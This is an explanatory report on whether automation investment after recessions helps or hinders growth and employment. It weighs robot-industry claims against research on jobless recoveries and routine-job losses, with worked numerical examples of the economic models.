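# Automation investment after recessions: its effect on growth and employment

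## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Automation investment is spending on machines or software that do tasks workers did before. Examples include robots that weld car bodies, airline check-in kiosks and AI systems that draft letters and write code. After recent recessions, industry groups, politicians and economists have argued about how this spending affects the recovery. Optimists expect new machines to make firms more productive, so that output grows and hiring follows. Pessimists expect firms to use the slump to replace people with machines, so that many jobs don't return when sales recover.

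### The two claims

On 14 May 2020, six days after the US government reported unemployment of 14.7%, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, issued a press release with "Robots Create Jobs" in its headline, *Post-COVID-19 Economy* (2020). The IFR predicted that robots would probably be "a critical determinant of productivity growth" after the pandemic. It expected companies to rethink their global supply chains and install more robots, which would revive industrial production in some regions, "bringing back jobs". It also conceded that, for the moment, the robot industry itself could not escape the downturn.

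Six years later, the federation put a number on its case. The International Federation of Robotics' position paper *The Impact of Robots* (August 2026) credits robots with "roughly 10% of total GDP growth in advanced economies". The summary gives no dates for this figure, and the paper later gives two versions of it. One, from a consultancy, is the share of growth in GDP per head from 1993 to 2016. The other, from an academic study, is the share of GDP growth in 17 European countries between 1993 and 2007, though the federation elsewhere describes the study's sample as 17 industrialised countries. Whichever version is right, it is an average over fourteen years or more, so it does not measure what robots add in the year or two after a recession.

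The International Federation of Robotics has an interest in the answer. Its members come from the robotics industry, industry associations and research institutes. One of its stated aims is to "promote and strengthen the robotics industry worldwide", and it supports policies that speed the adoption of robots. The 10% figure could still be right, and the federation's counts of robots are good enough that economists on both sides of the argument use them. But the position paper is advocacy, so its figures need checking one at a time.

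The opposite claim was common after the Great Recession of 2007–2009. In June 2011 a television interviewer asked President Obama why firms that were spending 26% more on equipment were not hiring. According to The Washington Times (2011), Obama answered that the economy was not yet growing fast enough, and that many businesses "have learned to become much more efficient" with far fewer workers. He gave cash machines and airport check-in kiosks as examples.

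The Associated Press' *Recession, tech kill middle-class jobs* (2013) sets out the mechanism more fully. In a recession, sales fall, and companies cut staff and turn to technology to do their work. When business improves, they find they don't need to rehire everyone. Webb Wheel, an Alabama maker of truck-brake parts, was making 25% more brake drums a year with computerised machines and had not added a factory worker in three years. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the reporters, "The jobs that are going away aren't coming back." By then, 42 months after the recession ended, the United States had regained 3.5 million of the 7.5 million jobs it lost.

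Some sceptics in the same article blamed the job losses on the collapse of the housing market and the global slump that followed, and thought that governments could bring back many of the jobs by spending more. Others pointed to work moving to China and India. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu gave the best-known academic version of the pessimists' claim, that routine jobs, which consist mostly of tasks that follow well-defined rules, disappear in recessions and do not return. The NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2013) summarises their argument. The debate has since moved on to AI. In November 2026, the Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession.

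### Recession, recovery and what the terms measure

A recession is a period, usually of several months or more, in which activity falls across most of the economy. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates recessions from the peak in activity to the trough, its lowest point.

A recovery begins at the trough, but economists don't agree on when it ends. In *The Mechanics of Recoveries*, Fatás and Mihov (2026) date the end to the quarter when rapid growth gives way to a slower, steadier pace, which they call a mature expansion. By that measure, American recoveries since the Second World War have lasted between one and seven quarters. In looser usage, a recovery lasts until employment returns to its previous peak, which can take years. The definition matters for automation because a firm that decides to buy a machine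 at the trough must still finance it, install it and train people to run it, and a short recovery may be over by then. In a jobless recovery, output grows again after a recession but employment keeps falling or stays flat.

Automation investment is easier to define than to measure. The International Federation of Robotics closely tracks industrial robots, which are reprogrammable factory machines that move in three or more axes. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million at work in 2025 and more than 600,000 newly installed that year. This count leaves out other kinds of automation, such as the cash machines and kiosks Obama mentioned and the computer-controlled machine that smooths and drills brake drums at Webb Wheel. Total spending on equipment is too broad a measure, because it includes delivery vans and replacement boilers that take over nobody's tasks.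 A study of robots and a study of equipment spending can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It follows that

output = hours worked × output per hour,

and, for small changes,

growth in output ≈ growth in hours + growth in output per hour.

Take a bakery whose staff work 100 hours a week and bake 200 loaves, or 2 an hour. Suppose hours rise by 1% to 101 and output per hour by 3% to 2.06 loaves. The bakery now makes 208.06 loaves, about 4% more. Suppose instead that hours rise by 3% to 103 and output per hour by 1% to 2.02. The bakery again makes 208.06 loaves. Customers see the same recovery either way, but the second bakery gives its staff three times as much extra work. (The odd 0.03% in the total is 1% of 3%, which the approximate rule ignores.)

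The official American figures also split output growth into hours and productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output of the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026, with hours contributing 0.3 percentage points and productivity 1.4. In the third quarter, the Bureau reported in December, output grew at 4.9% and hours did not grow, so all of the growth came from productivity. Since the end of 2019, output has grown by 2.7% a year, hours by 0.4% and productivity by 2.3%.

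The two claims about machines are less opposed than they sound, because output can recover quickly while jobs recover slowly, as usually happens in the United States. Fatás and Mihov find that when the recovery ends, GDP per head is 2.8% above its level before the recession and labour productivity is 6.4% higher, while the share of people in work is still 1.5% lower. (Employment counts people, not hours, so these figures need not add up as the bakery's do.) The figures don't show why output per hour rose, which could be due to new machines or several other things.

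### Four questions that evidence can answer

The optimists and the pessimists each run several claims together. Taken apart, they come to four questions:

1. Does a slump raise automation investment?
2. Does that investment raise output or productivity soon enough to matter in a recovery?
3. What happens to jobs in the firm that automates, in its industry, in its region and in the whole country?
4. Does the answer change when workers are scarce?

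Both camps' arguments depend on slumps raising automation investment, which neither can take for granted. The IFR's concession in 2020 that its industry cannot escape a downturn suggests the opposite, since it implies that customers put off orders. Testing the claim means comparing what firms bought with what they would have bought without a slump. A rise in equipment spending during a recovery, like the 26% in the question to Obama, may only be firms catching up on purchases they postponed.

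The main weakness of the 10% figure as an argument about recoveries is timing. Robots could well have accounted for a tenth of growth between 1993 and 2007 and still contribute almost nothing in the first year and a half after a trough. Economists studying this need quarterly or annual data, and need to know both when firms paid for the machines and when the machines began to run.

Whether automation appears to add or cut jobs can depend on whether a study looks at one firm, an industry or the whole country. Webb Wheel kept its factory workforce level while making many more drums. If it took those sales from a rival, the rival may have laid people off, and a study of Webb Wheel alone would miss it. Such a study would also miss any jobs added at truck makers if cheaper drums helped them sell more trucks. The net employment effect, which is what matters to the country, is the change in total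 jobs after losses in some firms, industries or places are set against gains in others. The International Federation of Robotics mixes evidence from different levels. It cites more hiring at plants that adopt robots, a gain of over 10 million jobs from automation in the European Union between 1999 and 2010, and a World Economic Forum forecast of 78 million more jobs worldwide by 2030, which covers AI and digitalisation as well as robots. It also grants that robots could harm wages and employment at rival companies that do not adopt them, so the gains at adopters should not be added up and treated as a national total.

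This report treats worker shortages as a separate question because so much of the federation's 2026 case depends on them. The position paper cites retiring baby boomers and more than 3 million vacant truck-driving jobs. A robot that does a job nobody applies for displaces no one. The May 2020 press release addressed the opposite situation, in which millions of people were newly out of work. Good results from a country short of workers are weak evidence about the effects of automation in a slump.

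### How researchers try to answer them

Four research designs come up again and again in this literature, and they differ in what they compare.

A before-and-after comparison measures the same group at two dates and attributes the difference to whatever happened in between. The International Federation of Robotics used one in 2020 to reject the conclusions that MIT's news office had drawn from research by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had found that robots reduced employment in blue-collar American communities between 1990 and 2007. The federation pointed out that the world's stock of industrial robots grew by about 65% between 2013 and 2018, while jobs in the American car industry rose by 22%, from 824,400 to 1,005,000. This does not justify rejecting the conclusions, because it sets a worldwide count of robots against one country's jobs, covers different years from Acemoglu's research,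 and does not account for Americans buying more cars in 2018 than in 2013. It cannot show how many people the car makers would have employed with fewer robots.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. If jobs grow by 3% in factories that automate and by 5% over the same years in similar factories that do not, the estimated effect of automation is minus 2 percentage points. This estimate is accurate only if jobs in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the machines. Researchers can show that this assumption is plausible, but they can't observe what would have happened.

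An instrumental variable is something that pushes some firms or places to automate more than others and affects their jobs only through that automation. For American car plants, it might be the number of robots that car makers in other countries install, because that number reflects better and cheaper robots, not economic conditions in Michigan. Researchers then use only the part of automation that the instrument predicts. Critics of such studies usually dispute that the instrument affects jobs only through automation. A worldwide boom in car sales, for instance, would raise both foreign robot purchases and jobs in Michigan.

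In a firm event study, researchers align firms by the year each first automated and track them for some years before and after, usually alongside firms that did not automate. If the automating firms were already growing faster than the others beforehand, automation probably did not cause all of their later growth. In the plant study by Liuchun Deng and colleagues, which the International Federation of Robotics cites, new hires jump by 24% in the year of adoption. Whether employment also rises depends on how many workers leave. A plant that normally hires 50 people a year and loses 50 would now hire 62, and its workforce would grow only if fewer than 62 left.

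### Why cause is hard to find

The main obstacle to testing is that booms, labour shortages and automation tend to occur together. Firms buy robots when orders are rising and they cannot find staff, and employment also holds up in those conditions. A position paper by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) notes that South Korea, Germany and Japan have many robots and very low unemployment, and presents this as a benefit of robots. But when it discusses Japan and Germany, it attributes the good results for jobs largely to strong demand growth and labour shortages. In its September 2026 release, the IFR also expects new factories in high-wage countries, and in countries short of workers, to drive demand for automation. If tight labour markets lead firms to buy robots, countries with many robots will have low unemployment even if the robots create no jobs.

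The pessimists face the same difficulty in reverse. A recession destroys jobs and also gives firms a reason to reorganise, so machines will be present wherever jobs have been lost, even if they did not cause the losses. A housing crash or a factory's move abroad would have a similar effect on the employment figures.

The surge in productivity that follows a recession is poor evidence of new technology. In a slump, firms run their machines below capacity and keep more staff than they need. When orders return, the same people and machines produce more per hour. Fatás and Mihov find that in recoveries, total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, appears to add 7.0 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. After they adjust for how intensively firms use their equipment and staff, the contribution falls to 0.9 points,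 and TFP grows no faster than in ordinary good times. Someone reading the unadjusted figures in 2010 or 2021 could easily have mistaken the return to full use of staff and machines for a wave of automation.

The United States has had only eight recessions since the end of 1969, each with its own causes, which is too few to answer the question by comparing them. Most researchers therefore compare industries or regions within a country, which gives them hundreds of cases instead of a handful. These comparisons miss any effect that automation has on all regions at once, such as lowering prices or raising incomes nationwide. So a study can show convincingly that regions with more robots lost jobs relative to regions with fewer, without showing whether the country as a whole lost any.

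## Theories of when firms automate and what happens to jobs

Economists have two opposing theories of how recessions affect automation. On the opportunity-cost view, recessions speed it up, because reorganising costs a firm least when its sales are low and it is laying people off anyway. On the demand-and-uncertainty view, recessions slow it down, because weak sales, uncertainty and tight credit hold back investment. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, call these the "Schumpeter hypothesis" and the "Kaldor-Keynes hypothesis", though they admit the labels are loose. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist known for "creative destruction", thought that recessions clear out weak firms, but he had no theory of when firms replace routine jobs with machines.

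### Why a slump might speed up automation

A firm that automates a production line pays for the machines and also loses output while the line is stopped. The lost output costs less in a slump. Suppose a line earns $500,000 a week above its running costs when fully busy, and fitting robots takes four weeks. In a boom, the stoppage costs $2 million. If a recession has halved orders, it costs $1 million, or close to nothing if another half-idle line can take over the work. Economists call theories built on this idea "pitstop" theories. Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite versions by Davis and Haltiwanger, by Aghion and Saint-Paul, and by Berger.

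However, robots may not get cheaper in a recession, and the firm has less cash to buy them. The argument therefore works best for changes that disrupt production but require little spending, such as merging two departments or moving clerks onto software the firm already owns. It works badly for an expensive machine that engineers can install over a weekend, since the installation disrupts little production.

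Layoffs are also easier in a slump. A firm that replaces clerks with software has less to explain to its remaining staff when it is already dismissing people than when profits are rising. Rabensteiner and Guschanski collect several reasons why recessions make layoffs easier. Charness and Levine argue that people think it fairer for an employer to respond to an outside shock than to initiate harm. Kudlyak and colleagues find that workers have fewer alternatives in a crisis, which makes it a good time for employers to dismiss less productive staff or reorganise. Koenders and Rogerson argue that managers care more about efficiency than growth once the firm's survival is in doubt. Pessimists explain jobless recoveries by arguing that firms put off unpopular changes during an expansion and make them all at once in a recession, so the jobs they cut were already obsolete and are not refilled when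 sales recover.

The third part of the argument concerns firms that close. In 1994 Caballero and Hammour, in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, modelled an industry in which each production unit uses the best technique available when its owner builds it, and never improves. All units cost the same to run, so the oldest earn the least. A unit closes when

price × output = running cost.

If each unit costs $1 a day to run and each item sells for 12.5 cents, a unit that makes 8 items a day just breaks even. If a recession pushes the price down to 12 cents, that unit takes in 96 cents a day and closes. Only units that make at least 8.33 items a day survive, and the average surviving unit is more modern than the average unit before the recession.

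Caballero and Hammour also found that the price falls less in a recession if firms build fewer new units, because less new output competes with the old. They call this the "insulating" effect of creation. If a new unit costs the same however fast the industry builds, insulation is complete. The industry absorbs the whole fall in demand by building fewer new units, and no old unit closes early. If building quickly is expensive, firms spread construction over time and some old units do close early. In American manufacturing data, job destruction varies much more over the business cycle than job creation does, so Caballero and Hammour concluded that insulation is weak. They also cite research by Bresnahan and Raff on car makers in the Great Depression, when most of the plants that closed were smaller, less productive workshops that still relied on skilled craftsmen, while mass producers were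 more likely to survive.

In Caballero and Hammour's model, a recession makes the average plant newer by closing old ones, while the building of new ones slows. Average productivity can therefore rise without firms buying more machines, which weakens the model as an argument for automation in slumps. Caballero and Hammour also say that this "cleansing" of old plants need not make recessions desirable.

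Caballero and Hammour's later work moved further from the optimistic reading. *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction* argues that an efficient economy would concentrate both job destruction and job creation in recessions, when the opportunity cost of moving workers is lowest. But because workers and owners cannot write contracts that cover everything, old jobs can disappear in the slump and new ones come only later. *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* (1999) combined theory with data on job flows, wages and finance and found that recessions reduce cumulative restructuring. A wave of closures at the bottom of a recession therefore does not by itself show that the recession modernised the economy.

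Tight credit is another reason to doubt that recessions remove the least productive firms, since a productive young firm may fail when its bank stops lending while an unproductive one with savings survives. In the model in *Credit Frictions and the Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (Osotimehin and Pappadà, 2017), credit limits changed which firms entered and left, but average firm-level productivity still rose after a recession, even one that began as a financial shock.

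### Why a slump might slow it down

The opposing view starts from the fact that firms buy machines to sell what the machines make. The Kaldor-Verdoorn law, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Petrus Johannes Verdoorn, links faster growth in demand to faster growth in productivity. When sales grow, firms invest in equipment that contains newer technology. They also specialise more and learn by doing, but these gains stop when a recession cuts demand.

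Uncertainty gives firms a reason to wait even when a machine looks profitable. Suppose a robot cell costs $1 million and cannot be resold. It will be worth $1.6 million to the firm if demand returns and $600,000 if it does not. If both outcomes are equally likely, buying now brings an expected gain of $100,000. Suppose instead the firm waits a year, gives up $100,000 of savings, and buys only if demand has returned. It then has an even chance of gaining $500,000 or nothing, for an expected gain of $250,000. Without the uncertainty, if the firm knew the cell would be worth $1.1 million, waiting would gain it nothing and it would buy at once. Economists call this approach "real options" because the chance to invest later has value, as a financial option does.

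Firms that do want to buy may not be able to borrow. This matters most for firms that rely on outside finance.

The two views differ in what they lead one to expect:

| | If the opportunity-cost view is right | If the demand-and-uncertainty view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Automation investment | Rises in a slump, or at least holds up better than other investment | Falls with sales and recovers with them |
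| Routine jobs | Disappear in bursts during recessions and do not return | Decline more slowly than they would have without the slump |
| Productivity | Gains lastingly from new methods and the exit of weak firms | Suffers lastingly, because firms keep older machines for longer |

Productivity is the least useful of the three tests in the early years, because output per hour jumps in most recoveries as firms put idle staff and machines back to work. Falling investment is not decisive either, since nearly every kind of investment falls in a recession. The better test is whether firms automated more where the slump was worse. American studies have mostly found that routine jobs disappeared faster in recessions, while Rabensteiner and Guschanski found that the Great Recession slowed the decline of these jobs in Western Europe. They suspect employment law explains part of the difference. Where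 the law makes dismissals expensive in good times and bad, a recession does not make layoffs much cheaper, and weak demand matters more.

### A threat that grows in booms

Both views concern firms that already have workers doing the job. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) instead models firms with vacancies. At the start of each quarter, a firm with a vacancy learns what it would cost to automate the post. If the cost is lower than the gain, the firm buys the machine and permanently withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it advertises, and if it finds nobody suitable, it can consider automating the post again the next quarter. Because firms automate only vacant posts, machines do not directly displace any workers.

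The machine still affects people who have jobs, because it gives the firm an alternative when it bargains over wages. In a simplified example, a worker produces $100 a day and would get $40 a day from benefits without the job. Each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what is left of the $100. If the firm has no alternative, $60 is left and the wage is $70. If the empty post is worth $10 a day to the firm because it could automate it later, $50 is left and the wage is $65.

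Now a boom raises the worker's output to $110. If the firm's fallback stayed at $10, the wage would rise by $5, to $70. But the boom also makes a machine more valuable, which raises the fallback. If the fallback rises to $16, the wage rises only to $67. Hiring is then more profitable than it would have been, so firms open more posts and unemployment falls further. Leduc and Liu solve their model with a linear approximation, so a slump has equal and opposite effects. The threat of automation weakens, wages fall by less than they otherwise would, and firms cut hiring by more.

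Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. When they held the probability of automation constant, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people, a standard measure of how hard it is to hire, became 31% less volatile.

In this model, the threat of automation rises in expansions rather than in slumps. The correlation between automation investment and output is 0.62 in the fitted model. Leduc and Liu report a correlation of 0.72 between the growth of American investment in information-processing equipment and GDP growth, but this is only a rough check, because that category includes many computers that replace nobody. The model's result also depends on their estimates of what machines cost and earn. After a general improvement in technology, firms in the model are at first more likely to automate, but after about six quarters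 they become less likely to, because by then the value of an open vacancy has risen more than the value of a machine.

The effect on employment is ambiguous. A machine removes a post that someone might have filled, but the option to automate also makes opening a post less risky, because a firm that fails to find a worker can automate the work instead. In the fitted model, an improvement in automation technology lowers unemployment. Leduc and Liu also studied 15 American industries from 2001 to 2019 and found that when computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries whose tasks were easier to automate. The mechanism depends on wages, but their evidence on wages is weaker, because the estimated effect in any one quarter is small and only marginally significant.

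### Three effects on jobs

Much of the research on automation and jobs uses a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which production consists of many tasks and firms choose whether a person or a machine does each one. How automation changes employment then depends on three effects. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises it when cheaper production expands sales and incomes. The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, raises it when new kinds of work appear, such as programming and web design.

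Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, note that these effects have largely offset one another in the past, because new tasks and occupations made up for the automated ones. They also cite research by David Autor and colleagues finding that displacement has grown stronger since about 1980 and that new kinds of work have not always made up for it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, falling wages can also slow automation. Displaced workers look for other jobs, which pushes wages down, so the next machine saves the firm less money.

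The three effects also work at different speeds. A firm can cut jobs the month a machine starts running, but customers take longer to respond to lower prices, and new occupations can take years to appear and to train people for. Automation that adds jobs over ten years could therefore still slow a recovery in employment during the first two.

### How far sales must rise

The size of the productivity effect depends heavily on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

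Suppose new machines let a furniture maker build each table with 20% less labour. The cost of a table falls by 10%, the maker cuts the price by the same 10%, and wages do not change. Employment is the number of tables sold multiplied by the labour in each, so, relative to its old level,

employment = 0.8 × 0.9^(−e),

where e is the price elasticity. The 0.8 is the displacement effect and the 0.9^(−e) is the productivity effect on the maker's own sales.

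If e is 1, sales rise by about 11% and employment falls by about 11%. If e is about 2.1, sales rise by 25%, which offsets the labour saved, so employment stays the same. If e is 3, sales rise by 37% and employment rises by about 10%. The formula leaves out new tasks, the people who build and maintain the machines, and any jobs created elsewhere when customers spend the money they save on tables.

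A machine that lowers costs a lot can be better for employment than one that lowers them only a little. Suppose the new equipment still cuts labour per table by 20% but is so expensive to buy and run that the price falls by only 2%. Sales must still rise by 25% to keep employment level, which now requires an elasticity of about 11. At e = 3, employment falls to 0.85 of its old level. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation: it replaces workers but saves little. A firm will buy such a machine anyway because it reduces the firm's own costs, while the displacement effect falls on the workers. Because the effect on jobs depends on the size of the saving, the number of robots a country installs is a poor guide to the jobs it will gain or lose unless one also knows how much cheaper the robots made production.

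The elasticity is also much higher for a single firm than for its industry. A furniture maker that cuts its price wins customers from other furniture makers, but if they all cut their prices, the only new sales come from people buying furniture they would not otherwise have bought.

In a hypothetical industry, ten table makers each employ 100 workers to build 100 tables. One automates and cuts its price by 10%. With a demand elasticity of 5, it sells 169 tables and needs about 135 workers. If total industry sales rise from 1,000 tables to 1,010, the nine rivals together sell 841 tables and employ 841 workers, down from 900. The automating firm has added 35 jobs and its rivals have lost 59, so the industry has lost 24.

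If the other nine firms then buy the same machines and match the price, the early adopter loses its advantage and the jobs it had added. With an industry elasticity of 1, the ten firms together sell 1,111 tables and employ 889 people, 87 fewer than when only one firm had the machines. This is why studies can find that firms add workers after they automate while their industries lose jobs.

### When lost wages mean lost customers

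The furniture example assumes that automation doesn't affect customers' incomes. But workers are also customers, and if enough firms automate at once, they may lose sales because workers have less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competition then pushes firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

In their model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much of its work to automate with AI. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the product, and owners spend nothing on it. Displaced workers recover part of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Each further task is harder to automate than the last.

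Suppose a person costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so each automated task saves $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Each automated task then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automates loses only $5 of this, and its rivals lose the other $30. It therefore keeps automating until converting the next task costs $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 loss. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop when the next task costs $35 to convert. If conversion costs rise evenly from $0 for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, competing firms automate 65% of their tasks, compared with 35% if they decided together.

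The excess is

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k,

where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task ($35), N is the number of firms and k is the cost of converting the hardest task ($100). In the example it is 30 percentage points. Both sides lose by it. Workers' income falls by about 45%, against 25% if the firms had held back. Profits rise by only about $1.60 for each original job, when they could have risen by $6.10. A non-binding agreement would not help, because each firm gains by automating up to 65% whatever the others do.

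The outcome is worst when AI saves firms little money. If AI costs $70 a task instead of $30, and converting tasks costs nothing, each automated task saves $30 but reduces the industry's sales by $35. Every firm still automates all its tasks because it bears only $5 of that loss, and all of them make lower profits than if none had automated.

If displaced workers found new jobs at their old pay, no sales would be lost and firms would not automate too much. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, because their rivals would share the benefit of the extra spending. A monopolist would stop at 35% of tasks, since it would bear the whole loss in sales itself. Falling wages would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it. Spending by owners would also reduce it, but only slightly. If owners spent half their profits on the product, the firms in the example would still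 automate about 61% of their tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales the firm's rivals lose, which is $30 in the example. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the firms' choice, because neither alters the gain from automating one more task.

How seriously to take this depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that total spending on the industry's product depends on workers' incomes and not on its price. In the terms of the furniture example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the industry's elasticity at 1, so lower prices can never increase that spending. This is also why they find that more productive AI makes the excess worse. Each firm expects to win customers from its rivals by producing more, but when all firms do so, the gains cancel out. They acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out customers' benefit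 from being able to buy more with the same money.

The other assumption is that workers spend a large part of their pay on what their own industry makes, but furniture workers, for example, do not spend half their wages on furniture. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model with many industries would make the problem worse, since layoffs in one would cut sales in all of them. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on demand in the whole economy, which central banks and governments try to manage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that firms are already in the trap. They suggest that the sign would be profits falling at the same time as mass layoffs, and displacement has not yet been large enough for that to show.

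Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model how the effects of automation depend on monetary policy. In their model too, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who save more of it. If policymakers do nothing, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output drops even though productivity has risen. If the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, led at first by investment.

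Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to the better outcome. Automation lowers firms' demand for labour, so real wages must fall at first to keep everyone in work. Because employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, real wages fall through higher prices instead, and the central bank has to choose between inflation and jobs. Later, weak consumption by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly set. Fornaro and Wolf also suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes. The limit on interest rates matters most after a deep recession, when rates may already be close to zero, as American rates were for seven years after December 2008. A wave of automation at such a time would reduce demand when the central bank had little room to offset the loss by lowering rates.

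## Jobs and output after recessions since 1970

The pessimists' claim arose from a change in American recoveries. After the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, employment began to grow within six months of the trough. After the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–2009, it kept falling for 17 to 23 months, although output recovered about as fast as before.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu traced this change to routine jobs in an NBER working paper, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2018. They measured monthly employment per person aged 16 and over from July 1967 to December 2017, using the government's main survey of households. They named each recession after the year of its trough and left out the 1980 recession because another began in 1981, too soon to measure a separate recovery.

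| Months from the trough until | 1970 | 1975 | 1982 | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employment began to grow | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| employment was back at its trough level | 16 | 10 | 4 | 31 | 55 | 76 |
| employment had regained half its loss | 27 | 23 | 10 | 38 | never | not by 2017 |
| output had regained half its loss | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

Payroll data, which come from employers instead of households, look much the same for 2001. According to *What Happened to the Great U.S. Job Machine?* (2004), payrolls shrank for another 21 months after the trough and ended just over a million jobs below it. The largest numbers in the table are harder to interpret because the population aged 16 and over includes retired people. The baby boomers began to reach 65 in 2011, so employment per head would have recovered slowly after 2009 even in a healthy labour market.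 The data stop before the pandemic recession, after which employment recovered much faster.

### Which jobs did not come back

Jaimovich and Siu sort occupations by their tasks. Routine jobs include office and sales jobs (secretaries, bank tellers and shop assistants) and manual jobs (machine operators, mechanics and assemblers). Most pay middling wages. Non-routine jobs are at both ends of the pay scale, with managers, doctors and programmers at the top and janitors, bartenders and home care aides at the bottom. Routine jobs made up 56% of employment in 1982 and 42% in 2017.

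Between 1990 and 2017, routine employment per head fell by about a quarter, and 88% of that fall came during the three recessions or in the six months before or after each one. Those months made up only about a fifth of the period.

Recessions have consistently hit routine jobs hardest. Routine jobs accounted for 97% of the net job loss in 1970 and 1975. In 1982, routine losses exceeded the net loss because other employment grew. The routine share was 89%, 91% and 94% in the recessions that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009. After the earlier recessions, routine employment began growing within seven months of the trough, but in the two years after those three later troughs it fell by a further 1.8%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

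Jaimovich and Siu recalculated the three jobless recoveries to find out how much the missing routine jobs mattered. They kept the actual path of non-routine employment after each trough, but replaced the path of routine employment with its average path after the troughs of 1970, 1975 and 1982, scaled to the size of the recent fall. Total employment would then have begun to grow 5, 5 and 7 months after the troughs of 1991, 2001 and 2009. It would have regained its trough level within 10, 10 and 18 months, when it actually took 31, 55 and 76. When they did the reverse, replacing the path of non-routine employment with its earlier one, total employment did not clearly recover in any of the three cases.

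This accounting exercise cannot show what would have happened without automation. The borrowed path turns upwards five months after the trough by construction. Routine jobs were about half of all jobs and the other half mostly held steady, so a quick recovery in total employment was almost guaranteed. The exercise also assumes that non-routine employment would have grown just as much if routine jobs had returned, although some people who lost routine jobs presumably took non-routine ones.

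The timing is better supported than the counterfactual because it also appears in individual states. Of 34 states that went through the 1982 recession, the median state regained 156% of its lost employment per head within two years. Of 35 states in the 2009 recession, only 8 gained any employment in the two years after the trough, and none returned to its earlier peak.

Jaimovich and Siu showed when the jobs were lost and what kind of jobs they were, but they have no data on what firms bought, so their evidence doesn't establish that machines replaced the workers. A firm can also cut a routine job because a supplier abroad now does the work or because customers no longer want the product.

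### Rival explanations

Jaimovich and Siu found that manufacturing accounts for 37% of the fall in routine employment since 1990 and construction for 6%, so the fall is not just a loss of factory and building jobs, which always suffer in recessions. They estimate that if manufacturing had recovered as it did after earlier recessions, employment would have regained its trough level 23 months after the 1991 recession instead of 31, but would still have been below that level two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions. A similar change for construction would have made almost no difference. Routine work is also not a proxy for low education. Among people whose education ended with high school, routine employment per head fell by 13.2% in the Great Recession and non-routine employment by 0.5%.

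Offshoring was the popular explanation for the slow rebound in jobs after the 2001 recession, but it probably accounts for little of it. Schultze (2004), in *Offshoring, Import Competition, and the Jobless Recovery*, argued that firms had not moved production abroad on a scale that could explain the missing jobs, because American output rose substantially after the recession. Output per worker rose even faster, and employment fell. Offshored work returns to the United States as imports, and Schultze concluded from the import data that offshoring affected few jobs compared with the millions affected by the jump in productivity. Mankiw and Swagel reviewed the research and also concluded that offshoring was unlikely to explain much of the slow rebound. These findings do not show that automation was responsible, because output per worker also jumps when firms work their existing staff harder,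 as they usually do early in a recovery.

Chinese imports are a stronger candidate, at least for the 2000s. In theory, when foreign competition shrinks an industry, other local industries should hire the workers it sheds. But the NBER's *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* summarises research that found few if any offsetting job gains in industries that imports did not affect. According to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), employment in the exposed areas began to recover strongly about a decade after the shock began, but the new jobs were mostly outside manufacturing and typically in low-wage sectors. The people who took them were disproportionately young, female, Hispanic, foreign-born or college-educated, and were not the workers whom imports had displaced.

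Chinese competition could have deepened two of the three jobless recoveries, but the timing does not fit well enough to explain why such recoveries became the norm. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, too late to cause the jobless recovery of 1991–92, and American imports from China dropped sharply in 2009.

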